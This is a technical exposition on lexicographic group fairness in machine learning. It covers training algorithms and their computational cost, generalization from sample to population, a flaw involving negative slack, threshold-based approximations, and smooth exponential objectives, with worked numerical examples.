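Gradient descent doesn't work on an error rate, because a small change in a classifier's parameters usually changes no predicted labels. For classification, the learner therefore chooses among whole classifiers with a method called Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round it adds up the penalties so far, adds random noise to the penalty for each training example, and finds the classifier with the lowest total penalty. The noise keeps the learner from reacting too predictably to the auditor.

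Finding that classifier is a cost-sensitive learning problem, in which some mistakes count more than others. A mistake on one person is weighted by the sum of w/m over all the groups the person belongs to, where w is a group's weight and m is its number of members in the sample. At equal group weights, a mistake in a group of 50 counts 100 times as much as a mistake in a group of 5,000.

The noise gives the learner a probability distribution over classifiers that is usually too large to write down, so the algorithm approximates it by solving the learning problem many times with fresh noise. The final result is also drawn at random, from a sample of the classifiers the learner has used.

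Diana and colleagues call the method oracle-efficient, meaning that the number of calls to the cost-sensitive learner grows only polynomially. The polynomial is very large. For a sample of n people whose smallest group has m members, the number of rounds at level j is

Tⱼ = 256 · (2α + j)² · n³ / (α⁴ · m²).

With n = 1,000, m = 100 and α = 0.05, level 1 requires about 5 trillion rounds. For three groups and a 5% chance of failure, each round involves about 7.7 billion calls to the learner. No one could run the algorithm with these settings, so although the theorem shows that the method converges, it gives no usable stopping time.

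Each call may also be computationally hard. For regression with a convex loss, the weighted problem stays convex because the weights are never negative, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. Cost-sensitive classification can be intractable in the worst case, so users have to rely on heuristics that often work well.

Both guarantees apply to the training sample. Whether they carry over to the population is a separate question.

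### Linear programs for a simpler problem

Henzinger and colleagues avoid the game in a problem with a simpler structure. They select a cohort, such as a committee or consumer panel, from a list of candidates. Each group assigns every candidate a value between 0 and 1, and a group's utility is the total value it assigns to the people selected. If the cohort has k places, one can define a group's loss as k minus its utility.

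The unknowns are the candidates' selection probabilities, and every expected group loss is linear in them. Each level of the lexicographic rule therefore becomes a linear program, with the same limits on sums of losses as before. Henzinger and colleagues credit Ogryczak and colleagues with observing that cumulative sums lead to the same optimum.

The later programs have exponentially many limits, but the ellipsoid method can solve them without listing the limits. It only needs a procedure that takes a proposed solution and either confirms that the solution meets every limit or returns a limit it violates. Sorting the group losses and checking their running totals does this quickly, as in the auditor's step. The total running time is polynomial in the number of candidates and groups.

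The programs can also include a chosen slack at each level. The result is then a trade-off approximation, by the argument above for common slacks.

A learner with a short list of trained classifiers could use the same approach, since the group losses are linear in the probabilities of drawing each classifier. For a full model class, the program would need a variable for every way the class can label the sample, so Diana and colleagues call a learner repeatedly instead.

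Henzinger and colleagues select each candidate independently, which keeps a group's actual utility close to its expected utility. With 100 candidates and 50 expected places, a group with an expected utility of 25 receives at least half of that in more than 95% of draws. An arbitrary lexicographically optimal lottery might give the group that much in only a third of draws.

### Why deterministic solutions are harder

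If the cohort must be a single fixed set of k people, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest set of elements that includes at least one member of each set in a given collection.

To translate that problem, we can treat each element as a candidate and each set as a group that values its own members at 1 and everyone else at 0. A group's loss is k if the cohort contains none of its members, and at most k − 1 otherwise. The largest loss can therefore be k − 1 or less only if some k candidates hit every set. Because all losses are whole numbers, estimating the minimax loss with an error below 0.5 would be enough to determine whether such candidates exist. The difficulty therefore arises at level 1, where lexicographic fairness is the same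 as minimax fairness.

Hartman and colleagues find a similar contrast between fixed and random choices in allocating indivisible goods among people whose utility is the sum of the values of the items they receive. Finding a fixed allocation that maximizes the lowest utility is NP-hard. But giving each item to the person who values it most maximizes total utility, and their 2024 reduction uses this method to find an exactly optimal lottery in polynomial time.

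The problem can remain hard even when random draws are allowed. When utilities are submodular, meaning that additional items bring diminishing returns, it is NP-hard to find a lottery that guarantees more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. Hartman and colleagues' method reaches 63% with high probability, or 50% with certainty.

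## Whether fairness on the training sample carries over to the population

The training algorithm returns a model that is fair on the training sample. Each group's loss in the population differs slightly from its loss on the sample, and differences of that size were enough to make the naive definition unstable. Any guarantee for the population therefore has to show that convex lexifairness still holds despite these differences.

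### Accurate losses are enough only at level 1

Let β be a number such that, for every model in the class and every group, the sample loss and the population loss differ by at most β. Statisticians call this condition *uniform convergence*. It has to cover all models at once because the learner chooses its model after seeing the sample. For example, the class might include a lookup table of the training labels, which makes no errors on the sample but may make many on new cases.

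Uniform convergence is enough for minimax fairness to carry over from the sample to the population. The minimax loss and any one model's largest group loss each change by at most β, so a model within α of the minimax loss on the sample is within α + 2β of it in the population.

This argument fails at level 2, where the learner compares a model only with those kept at level 1. In the three-group example, a gap g of 0.002 on group A determines whether the learner keeps every mixture of h₁ and h₂ or only h₁.

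Diana and colleagues therefore show that the same models can remain eligible in both the sample and the population, if the slack can vary by model. They don't try to show that the sample targets are close to the population targets.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose uniform convergence with error β holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any model that is convex lexifair up to level ℓ on the sample with tolerance α is also convex lexifair up to level ℓ in the population, with tolerance α + 2ℓβ.

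The proof starts from the slacks αⱼ(h) that make the model pass on the sample, and constructs new slacks τⱼ(h) for the population. Write tⱼ(h, S) and tⱼ(h, P) for the sum of the j largest group losses of h on the sample and in the population. Assume that the same set Fⱼ₋₁ of models has survived the first j − 1 levels in both, which is certainly true at the start, when the set is the whole class. Let mⱼ(S) and mⱼ(P) be the smallest sums that any model in this set achieves on the sample and in the population. The new slack is

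τⱼ(h) = αⱼ(h) + [tⱼ(h, P) − tⱼ(h, S)] + [mⱼ(S) − mⱼ(P)].

The first bracket is the sampling error in the model's own sum, and the second is the sampling error in the target. In the population, h survives level j if

tⱼ(h, P) ≤ mⱼ(P) + τⱼ(h).

Substituting the formula for τⱼ(h) cancels both population terms and leaves

tⱼ(h, S) ≤ mⱼ(S) + αⱼ(h),

which is the condition for surviving on the sample. So exactly the same models survive level j in both, and by induction this holds at every level. The same substitution turns the final test on the sample into the final test in the population.

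The last step is to bound the new slack. Each group loss is off by at most β, so a sum of j losses is off by at most jβ. The smallest such sum in a fixed set is also off by at most jβ. Each bracket is therefore at most jβ, so τⱼ(h) is at most α + 2jβ, which is at most α + 2ℓβ because j ≤ ℓ.

As an example, suppose g is 0 in the sample and 0.002 in the population. The learner returns the even draw, which is exactly lexifair on the sample, so every αⱼ(h) can be zero. At level 1 the population slacks are as follows:

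| Model | Largest loss, sample | Largest loss, population | Population slack τ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even draw | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.002 |

Each model gets just enough slack to remain a candidate, so all mixtures reach level 2 in the population, as they did on the sample. The even draw has the smallest second sum on both the sample and the population, so only it remains. The third target in the population is therefore the even draw's own third sum, 1.001, which the even draw meets. Under the naive definition, the even draw missed its third target by 0.249.

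The theorem allows a slack of up to 2 · 3 · 0.002 = 0.012 here, six times as much as the example uses.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The theorem is useful only if β is small. For classifiers, β depends on the size of the smallest group and on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with nine features and a constant term have a VC dimension of 10.

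Randomizing doesn't increase β, because a mixture's sampling error is a weighted average of the errors of the classifiers it draws from.

To keep the population tolerance at 2α, the learner needs 2ℓβ to be at most α. Diana and colleagues show that this holds with probability 1 − δ if every group has at least on the order of

ℓ² · (d · log n + log(K/δ)) / α²

members in the sample, where d is the VC dimension, n the total number of examples and K the number of groups. The result leaves out a constant factor.

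If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the expression in parentheses is about 149 for three groups, a VC dimension of 10, 2 million examples and δ = α = 0.05.

| Levels covered | Members needed in every group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 239,000 |
| 3 | 537,000 |

These numbers depend heavily on the constant in the bound on β. If it is 1 instead, the requirement is four times as large, and three levels need more than 2 million members of every group.

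The smallest group also determines the size of the whole data set. If it makes up 5% of the population, the learner needs about 12 million examples in total, even with the more favorable constant. The guarantee is still fairly loose with this much data, because each sum may exceed its population target by up to 0.15, including the extra α in the final test.

The factor ℓ² comes from bounding sums of losses. Diana and colleagues' earlier definition bounds each sorted loss separately. Since no sorted loss can move by more than β, they prove the same theorem for that definition with a tolerance of α + 2β. The sample size then has no factor of ℓ², and 60,000 members per group are enough at any level. Part of this difference arises because a tolerance of 0.05 on a sum of three losses is stricter than a tolerance of 0.05 on each.

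A learner with a short list of finished classifiers can use less data. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are fixed in advance and the model class consists only of their mixtures. The learner then needs fresh data only to estimate the losses of two classifiers on three groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 39,500 members per group keep all six estimation errors below 0.05/6 with 95% probability. This calculation has no hidden constant, but it guarantees fairness only relative to mixtures of these two classifiers, even if a better model exists outside that class.

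### Noise breaks the trade-off definition

No guarantee is possible in general for the trade-off definition, because noise much smaller than the tolerance ε can make a trade-off approximation fail. Such a guarantee would be preferable, since the trade-off definition is stricter and simpler than the one in the theorem.

In the three-group example, let ε be 0.1, and suppose g is 0.002 in the sample and 0 in the population, so the noise is only ε/50. On the sample, h₁ is the exact lexicographic optimum. Every mixture that lowers the second-largest loss raises the largest loss a little, which is a valid reason to keep h₁ under the trade-off definition.

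This reason no longer holds in the population. The even draw has the same largest loss as h₁, and its second-largest loss is 0.25 lower, or 2.5ε. So h₁ fails, even though no loss on the sample differed from its population value by more than 0.002.

Adding the noise to the tolerance doesn't help. The tolerance would be ε + 2β = 0.104, but h₁ passes in the population only if it is at least 0.25. More accurate measurement doesn't help either, as long as the gap in the sample is positive. If g were 0.00002 in the sample, the noise would be ε/5000 and h₁ would fail by the same amount.

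The definition fails because it treats any harm at an earlier position as decisive, however small. This causes no problem when the losses are exact and only the solver is inaccurate, the case Hartman and colleagues had in mind. But when the losses are estimates, a harm smaller than the noise may not exist.

Under the weaker definition by Diana and colleagues, h₁ is acceptable in the population, even though it gives group B twice the loss it has under the even draw and gains nothing at the first position. It is acceptable because of the slacks in the proof.

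### Slack below zero

With g = 0.002 in the sample and g = 0 in the population, the proof assigns these slacks at level 1:

| Model | Largest loss, sample | Largest loss, population | Population slack τ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even draw | 0.501 | 0.5 | −0.001 |
| h₂ | 0.502 | 0.5 | −0.002 |

The even draw now has negative slack. It could pass level 1 only if its largest loss were 0.001 below the lowest that any model can achieve, which is impossible. The same is true of every other mixture that uses h₂, so only h₁ remains. h₁ then meets every later target, because the targets are its own sums.

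Both approximate definitions formally require only that the largest slack of any model be at most α. They set no lower limit, so slacks can be negative, although the definitions are easiest to understand if slack has its ordinary meaning of an allowance of zero or more. The 2021 conference version by Diana and colleagues has the same wording. The appendix proof for single sorted losses constructs its slacks in the same way, so they can be negative too.

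Diana and colleagues do not discuss what this permits. Take any model h whose largest loss is within α of the minimax loss, and choose the slacks as follows:

1. At level 1, give h a slack of α and every other model a negative slack.
2. At every later level, give h a slack of zero.

Only h remains after level 1, since no other model can go below the minimum. From then on h is compared only with itself, so it passes at every level. Conversely, any model that passes must have a largest loss within 2α of the minimax loss. As written, the definition therefore requires little more than approximate minimax fairness, however many levels it has.

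The classifier h₀ from the first example misclassifies half of every group, yet the definition can accept it. In the class of all mixtures of h₀, h₁ and h₂, where every model has a loss of 0.5 on A, h₀ passes at all three levels with any tolerance, even zero. The definition was supposed to coincide with the exact rule at zero tolerance, but the proof of this sets every slack to exactly zero, which the definition's wording doesn't require.

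Diana and colleagues write the size of the slack with a symbol that normally refers to absolute values, so the problem might be partly a slip of notation. Limiting the absolute value to α would restore the exact rule at α = 0, but the trick would still work at any positive α, because the negative slacks can be as close to zero as one likes.

The generalization theorem remains true under this reading, but its conclusion adds almost nothing to the simple argument for minimax fairness, which already shows that the largest loss carries over from the training sample to the population.

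Negative slack can also undermine the proof for the training algorithm. In that proof, the slack at each level is the estimate ηⱼ minus the smallest sum achievable under the earlier estimates, and the proof bounds it only from above. Suppose the algorithm finds the exact equilibrium at each level in the three-group example with g = 0.002 and α = 0.01.

At level 1, η₁ is 0.5. At level 2, the penalty budget is 201, and the equilibrium is the even draw with η₂ = 0.75. The even draw lowers η₂ by 0.25 compared with h₁, which is more than the penalty of 201 · 0.001 = 0.201. But the only model with a largest loss of at most 0.5 is h₁, whose second sum is 1. The slack at level 2 is therefore −0.25, and level 3 begins with limits that no model can meet.

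The algorithm still returns the even draw in this case. The even draw qualifies with a common slack of 0.001 at level 1 and none at later levels, but the proof doesn't establish that it qualifies.

### Keeping the slack above the noise

Setting a lower limit on the slack in the sample fixes this. In the formula for τⱼ(h), the two brackets together can reduce the slack by at most 2jβ. If every model has a sample slack of at least 2ℓβ at every level, then every population slack is at least zero, and the trick above no longer works.

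With nonnegative slack, a model that attains the minimum at some level always passes that level. In the class that contains h₀, all models tie at level 1, so all pass. The even draw has the smallest sum at levels 2 and 3, and h₀ can pass them only if the tolerance is at least 0.25.

A model that meets the stronger requirement exists if the minima exist. The learner can use the same slack of 2ℓβ for every model at every level, and choose from the models that remain at the end. This needs no extra data, because the sample size given above already makes 2ℓβ at most α. A learner who uses a slack of exactly α at every level gets population slacks between 0 and 2α.

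In the case that broke the trade-off definition, with g = 0.002 in the sample and 0 in the population, the repair changes which model qualifies. The error β is 0.002, so with three levels the common slack is 0.012. On the sample, the steps are:

- At level 1 the cap on the largest loss is 0.512, and every mixture survives.
- At level 2 the smallest sum is 0.751, from the even draw. The sum for h₁ is 1, so h₁ drops out.
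- At level 3 only mixtures close to the even draw remain, with p between about 0.476 and 0.524. Their third sums differ by less than 0.0001, so all of them pass.

The even draw is exactly lexifair in the population, so the learner ends at or near the right model even though the sample points to h₁. h₁ would pass this test on the sample only if the tolerance were about 0.125.

The repair can reject the exact optimum. If g is also 0.002 in the population, h₁ is the exactly lexifair model there, but the learner still rejects it. With noise of 0.002, the learner can't distinguish this population from one in which g is 0, and the even draw satisfies the approximate definition in both.

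A lower limit of zero also leaves the population definition weaker than the trade-off definition. With g = 0.002 and a tolerance of 0.001, h₂ still passes, as it did under the version for single sorted losses. But the proof supports a tighter rule. If all models have the same slack on the sample, their population slacks at level j can differ by at most 2jβ. Adding that limit to the definition would stop anyone from choosing slacks to favor a particular model, and h₂ would fail whenever β is small enough.

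All of this requires the learner to know an upper bound on β. The theoretical bound has an unspecified constant, and a learner who sets the slack too low may again end up with negative slack in the population. If the learner instead evaluates a short list of classifiers on fresh data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a numerical value for β.

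## Definitions that ignore differences below a threshold

A common slack larger than the noise protects a learner against errors in the data. Henzinger and colleagues fix the slack for another reason: even if the learner knows every loss exactly, a very small difference in loss may not matter enough to outweigh a large difference for someone else.

In their two-group example, the exact rule picks losses of (0.99, 0.99) over (1, 0). A practitioner who regards differences below 0.05 as insignificant might prefer (1, 0), since the worst-off group's loss is about the same either way and the other group's loss drops from 0.99 to 0.

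### A slack of exactly ε at every level

The *significant recursive approximation* is the recursive approximation with every slack set to ε, instead of allowing each to be anything from 0 to ε. S₀ is the whole class, and each later set Sⱼ contains the models in Sⱼ₋₁ whose j-th largest loss is at most ε above the smallest j-th largest loss in Sⱼ₋₁. A model passes if it belongs to the last set, S_K. If the minima exist, at least one model passes, because a model with the smallest j-th largest loss in Sⱼ₋₁ stays in Sⱼ.

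Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the change with two options, which written as losses are (0.95, 0.5) and (1, 0). Let ε = 0.05. At level 1, the lowest maximum loss is 0.95, so the cap is 1 and both options stay. At level 2, the lowest second-largest loss is 0, so the cap is 0.05 and (0.95, 0.5) is eliminated. The recursive approximation accepts both options, because it also allows a slack of zero at level 1, which would leave only (0.95, 0.5).

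They also prove that, among all choices of slacks of at most ε, using ε at every level gives the lexicographically best list of targets. The list has one target for each level, and the j-th target is the smallest j-th loss in Sⱼ₋₁. The first target is the minimax loss whatever the slacks are. More slack at level 1 keeps more models, so the second target can only fall or stay the same. If it falls, the list is already better. If it stays the same, the full slack also keeps at least as many models at level 2, and the argument repeats for the third target.

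Every accepted model's j-th sorted loss is at least the j-th target and at most ε above it. The sorted losses of any two accepted models therefore differ by at most ε at each position. The recursive approximation has no such limit, and in the three-group example it accepted models with third losses anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

### The three-group example with a threshold of 0.05

In the earlier example of mixing h₁ and h₂, with ε = 0.05 and a gap g of 0.002, 0 or −0.002, every mixture has a largest loss of at most 0.502, so all of them pass level 1. The equal mixture has the smallest second loss, 0.25, so the cap at level 2 is 0.30 and only mixtures with p from 0.4 to 0.6 pass. Their third losses are between 0.2 and 0.25, so they all pass level 3.

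| | g = 0.002 | g = 0 | g = −0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Accepted p | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Targets | (0.5, 0.25, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.2) | (0.498, 0.25, 0.2) |

A learner who cannot tell these three populations apart no longer needs to. However, no model has exactly the target losses, because a second loss of 0.25 requires p = 0.5, which makes the third loss 0.25 as well.

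This stability requires giving up the exact optimum. When g = 0.002, the exact rule selects h₁, whose second loss of 0.5 is above the cap of 0.30. h₁ would pass only with a threshold of at least 0.25.

Hartman and colleagues considered a similar rule with a relative tolerance and rejected it for this reason. They expect a good notion of approximation to accept every exact optimum. In their example, the exact optimum has utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and another solution has 0.9, 1,000 and 1,000. Dividing by 1,000 and converting to losses gives (0.999, 0.998, 0.997) for the exact optimum and (0.9991, 0, 0) for the other solution. If the tolerance is 10% of the accuracy, the other solution passes level 1. The second target is then based on that solution, and the exact optimum cannot come close to meeting it.

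That requirement makes sense for someone who wants the exact optimum but has an imperfect solver. It makes less sense for someone who objects to the exact rule because, as in this example, the exact optimum can misclassify almost everyone to spare the worst-off group one mistake in ten thousand. It is therefore better to judge the significant recursive approximation as a different fairness criterion.

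### Why a fixed slack limits the damage

With random draws, a slack of s at level 1 limits how strongly the second target can react to a small change in the cap. Suppose the cap on the largest loss is γ₁ + s, and h achieves the smallest possible second loss, v. If the cap falls slightly, the learner can mix h with a minimax model, whose losses are all at most γ₁. When the minimax model has probability w, the losses are as follows:

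- The group with the highest loss under h has a loss of at most γ₁ + (1 − w) · s.
- Every other group has a loss of at most v + w · γ₁.

Lowering the cap by w · s therefore raises the best second loss by at most w · γ₁, or at most γ₁/s per unit that the cap is lowered.

In the three-group example, γ₁ is 0.5, so a slack of 0.05 limits the rate to 10 for any positive gap g. At the exact minimum, the rate is 0.5/g, or 250 when g = 0.002.

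A graph of the best second loss against the cap shows the reason. If only one particular group is allowed to have the highest loss, randomizing among models makes the curve convex, and the curve never rises because a looser cap only adds models. It is therefore steepest at its left end, where the cap equals the minimax loss. The best second loss overall is the lowest of these curves, one for each group, so the same limit on steepness applies to it. In the example, the curve drops from 0.5 to 0.25 as the cap rises from 0.5 to 0.501, then stays flat. The exact rule puts the cap at the top of the drop, while a slack of 0.05 puts it well into the flat part.

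The limit also covers errors in the measured losses. If no group loss changes by more than β, every model that met the old cap with 2β to spare meets the new one. The second target then changes by at most

β · (1 + 2γ₁/s).

For β = 0.002 and s = 0.05 this is 0.042, whereas the same errors could move the exact second target by 0.25. With s = 0.004 the bound is about 0.5, which guarantees nothing here, so the slack has to be large compared with the noise. (For all levels together, Henzinger and colleagues prove that a model accepted on noisy losses meets a version of the definition whose slack varies by up to 2β either way.)

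A fixed slack reduces sensitivity even on the curved convex set from Abernethy and colleagues, which is unstable at every tolerance. Raising the slack at level 1 from 0.05 to 0.051 lowers the best second loss on that set from about 0.365 to about 0.364. The extreme sensitivity occurs only near a slack of zero.

### The third level needs sums

The mixing argument covers level 2 only. Limits on single sorted losses can leave a gap in the set of surviving mixtures, and then a small change can still cause a jump at level 3. Consider all random draws between two classifiers, with ε = 0.05:

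| Classifier | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| f₂ | 0.499 | 0.55 | 0 |

Every mixture passes level 1. The smallest second loss is 0.45, under f₁, so the cap at level 2 is 0.50. f₂ has a second loss of 0.499, so it passes level 2, as do the mixtures that draw it at least 98% of the time. Only f₂ and these mixtures pass level 3, because f₂ makes no mistakes on C.

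Now suppose the loss of f₂ on A is 0.501. Then f₂ and the mixtures close to it fail level 2, and the definition accepts only mixtures that draw f₂ between 39% and 50% of the time. Two more mistakes per thousand members of A raise the loss on C from less than 0.01 to at least 0.225.

Applying the fixed slack to the sums of the largest losses removes this jump, because the set of surviving models is then convex at every level. The accepted probabilities of drawing f₂ range from 0.875 to 1 in the first case and from about 0.855 to 0.98 in the second. A mixing argument also works at level 3, but the mixture must leave room under two caps at once, and the resulting limit grows as 1/s² instead of 1/s.

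Henzinger and colleagues propose computing significant approximations with their linear programs by setting every slack to ε. Those programs limit sums, so their results do not always satisfy the definition. When f₂ has a loss of 0.501 on A, the last program returns the mixture that draws f₂ about 98% of the time, but that mixture fails the definition at level 2. The programs are a better choice than the definition for a learner who wants stability.

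### When the candidates are a finite list

Without random mixtures of classifiers to smooth the change, the threshold moves the jump to a new place. Suppose the two options have group losses (1, 0) and (m, m), and ε = 0.05. If m is 0.951, the cap at level 1 is 1.001, so (1, 0) survives and then wins at level 2. If m is 0.949, the cap is 0.999 and (1, 0) drops out. Lowering m by 0.002 therefore raises the second group's loss from 0 to 0.949.

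The exact rule makes the same kind of jump at m = 1. A jump at m = 0.95 is easier to defend because the worst-off group gains 0.05 from the switch rather than a tiny amount. But a measured loss can fall on the wrong side of 0.95 as easily as on the wrong side of 1. With a short list of candidates, the learner can at least check whether any of them lies within the noise of a cap, and collect more data if one does.

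### Comparing models in pairs

Putting the threshold into the trade-off condition would be simpler. A model would pass if every alternative that lowers one of its sorted losses by more than ε also raises an earlier one by more than ε. People affected by the model could then check any proposed replacement without knowing the whole model class.

But sometimes no model passes this test. In losses, with ε = 0.05, the example by Henzinger and colleagues has four options:

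| Option | Largest loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.2 |
| X | 0.975 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.925 | 0.5 |

Replacing Z with Y lowers the second loss by 0.1 and raises the largest by only 0.025, so Z fails. Replacing Y with X, or X with W, changes the losses by the same amounts, so Y and X also fail. W fails because replacing it with Z lowers the largest loss by 0.075.

Psychologists have known about such cycles for decades. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats applicants within 3 IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and chooses the more experienced one. Among three applicants, the employer can then prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

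Tversky also found people who choose this way. From 18 students he selected eight whose choices between gambles suggested the pattern, and six of them went on to choose in cycles. One student, asked whether his method might lead to cycles, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." An auditor who compares models two at a time could also choose in cycles without noticing.

The significant recursive approximation avoids the cycle by comparing every option with a single best value at each level. The lowest maximum loss across the options is 0.925, so adding the tolerance of 0.05 gives a cap of 0.975, which excludes W. Among the remaining options, X has the lowest second-largest loss, 0.3, and no other is within 0.05 of it.

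However, the choice now depends on which classifiers are compared, so adding one that nobody would use can change which of the others counts as fair. Z is not chosen, but removing it raises the smallest maximum loss to 0.95 and the cap to 1. W then falls within the cap and beats X at level 2.

### Relaxed minimax fairness

*Relaxed minimax fairness*, from Diana and colleagues' minimax paper, uses a threshold only once. It selects the model with the lowest overall error among models whose loss on every group is at most γ. If γ = γ₁ + ε, this cap is the same as at level 1 of the significant recursive approximation, and minimizing overall error replaces all later levels.

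The useful values of γ run from the minimax loss to the largest group loss of the most accurate model, above which the cap has no effect on the choice. This range can be very narrow. In the three-group example with g = 0.002 and the earlier group sizes of 20%, 50% and 30%, the most accurate model is h₂. Its largest group loss is 0.502, so any cap of 0.502 or more selects it, and C bears the errors.

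The lowest achievable overall error is a convex function of the cap, so it is stable for the same reason as the second target, but the selected model may not be stable. If B and C each make up 40% of the population, a mixture has an overall error of 0.3 + 0.2 · g · p. With a slack of 0.05, the rule selects h₁ when g = 0.002 and h₂ when g = −0.002. The errors move from B to C, just as they do under the exact rule, while the overall error changes by less than 0.001. Minimizing the second-largest loss prevents this because it favors dividing the errors between B and C.

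Agarwal, Dudík and Wu use a cap that does not depend on the minimax loss. Their *bounded group loss*, from *Fair Regression* (2019), minimizes the overall loss subject to a cap set in advance for each group. Such a cap doesn't change with the estimate of γ₁, but it may be impossible to meet. In the three-group example, no model meets a cap of 0.49 on every group. *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* (2023) points out that a standard convex solver can find a suitable model when one exists and all the losses are convex in the parameters.

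### Who should choose the threshold

A threshold permits avoidable harm to the worst-off group. If that group has 100,000 people, a model accepted with ε = 0.05 may make 5,000 more mistakes on them than necessary.

Some of this harm may benefit nobody. For example, models with losses of (0.5, 0.3) and (0.549, 0.34) both pass, although the second is worse at both positions. The learner can avoid this by choosing an accepted model that is Pareto optimal. A model that improves on an accepted one for some group without harming any other meets the same caps, so it is also accepted.

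The harder case is a small harm to the worst-off group that brings large gains to others. The usual reply is that forbidding every such trade is implausible. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2008), in *On the Possibility of Nonaggregative Priority for the Worst Off*, reject absolute priority, under which a tiny gain for someone badly off outweighs huge gains for any number of other people. According to Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, Rawls did not intend absolute priority either, but gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst off.

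This reply supports having some threshold but doesn't determine its size. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefansson observe that most theorists consider leximin too extreme, but that these theorists say surprisingly little about how much priority the worse off should have instead.

There may be no fully satisfactory compromise. Fleurbaey and colleagues look for a ranking with two properties:

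- A small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough.
- A gain to a worst-off person outweighs sufficiently small losses to the best off, however many of them there are.

They prove that no ranking with both properties can also meet three standard conditions: it contains no cycles, it places whatever is better for everyone higher, and its order stays the same when the whole population is copied. The pairwise threshold violates the first condition, and the recursive definition avoids cycles only by making the choice depend on the list of options.

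Statistics can give a lower limit for ε, since a threshold smaller than the noise provides little stability. How much harm is acceptable is a separate question. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes the weight a planner gives to a group's errors from the amount of data about that group, and notes that oversampling a group does not necessarily give it more weight.

Noise alone should not determine the threshold ε. The noise is usually largest for the smallest group, so poor data about that group would then allow more harm to the worst-off group, which may be the same one. Before they see which groups would gain, the people accountable for the model should decide how many extra mistakes per thousand members are tolerable. If the noise exceeds that number, they need more data or a simpler model class, because raising ε would only hide the problem.

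They should also measure the harm relative to the current minimax loss, not the previous model's loss. A team that replaced Z with Y, then X, then W would raise the largest loss by only 0.025 each time, but by 0.075 in total, which is more than the threshold allows.

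## Smooth objectives in place of the ordered comparison

A threshold allows the worst-off group's loss to rise by up to ε for any gain elsewhere, however small, and rules out a larger rise however large the gain. A learner can instead minimize a single smooth function of the group losses, under which more harm to the worst-off group requires a larger benefit to others.

### The sum of exponentials

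The *exponential objective* has one parameter c, a positive number, and adds up one term for each of the K groups:

exp(c · L₁(h)) + … + exp(c · L_K(h)).

The learner chooses the model with the smallest sum. When c is close to zero, each term is approximately 1 + c · Lₖ(h), so the learner in effect minimizes the average of the group losses, weighting every group equally regardless of size.

When c is large, the largest loss dominates the sum. At c = 100, a loss of 0.5 contributes about 22,000 times as much as a loss of 0.4. If two models have the same largest loss, those terms cancel in the comparison and the second-largest losses matter most. Minimizing the sum therefore tends to pick the same model as the lexicographic rule.

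Unlike the lexicographic rule, the sum allows trade-offs between positions. A tiny rise in a loss of 0.5 adds as much to the sum as a rise exp(0.25c) times as large in a loss of 0.25. That factor is about 12 at c = 10 and about 72 billion at c = 100. The objective therefore avoids Sen's complaint about "how much" and "how many". It ranks (0.51, 0, 0) above (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) as long as c is below about 110. If a thousand other groups stood to gain instead of two, that limit would rise to about 690.

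### The effect of c in the three-group example

In the example where the naive definition failed, the losses are 0.5 + g · p on A, 0.5 · (1 − p) on B and 0.5 · p on C, where p is the probability of drawing h₂. The table gives the p that minimizes the exponential objective.

| c | g = 0.002 | g = 0 | g = −0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0.5 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
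| 100 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| Lexicographic rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.996 |

At c = 10, two mistakes in a thousand on group A barely change the model, but at c = 100 they move most of the avoidable errors from one group to the other, almost as they do under the lexicographic rule. Raising c to get closer to the lexicographic optimum therefore also brings back that rule's sensitivity to error.

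The first row is just as unstable, but for a different reason. The losses on B and C always add up to 0.5, so the average loss depends on p only through the tiny gap on A. The choice is least sensitive near c = 4, where sharing the errors between B and C clearly lowers the objective but the loss on A does not yet dominate it.

Sampling noise can be much larger than 0.002. With 1,000 members of A, the standard error of the measured gap was about 0.022. At c = 10, measured gaps of 0.022 and −0.022 give p = 0.44 and 0.55, but at c = 100 they give p = 0.06 and 0.90.

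### When a large c leads to the lexicographic optimum

An attainable set is lexicographically stable if a sufficiently accurate level-by-level search ends near the lexicographic optimum. Abernethy and colleagues prove that, for such sets, the minimizer approaches this optimum as c grows, in the sense that the amount by which any sorted loss exceeds its target shrinks to zero.

The main step compares the minimizer h with any model h′ that does no worse at the first k − 1 positions. The first k − 1 terms of h′ are no larger than those of h, so the remaining terms of h cannot add up to more than those of h′, or h′ would have the smaller sum. The remaining terms of h include exp(c · sₖ(h)). The remaining terms of h′ number K − k + 1, and none exceeds exp(c · sₖ(h′)). Taking logarithms gives

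sₖ(h) ≤ sₖ(h′) + ln(K − k + 1)/c.

The minimizer is therefore a trade-off approximation with tolerance ln(K)/c, so a level-by-level search with that tolerance could also return it. A stable set requires only that the tolerance shrink to zero, which it does as c grows.

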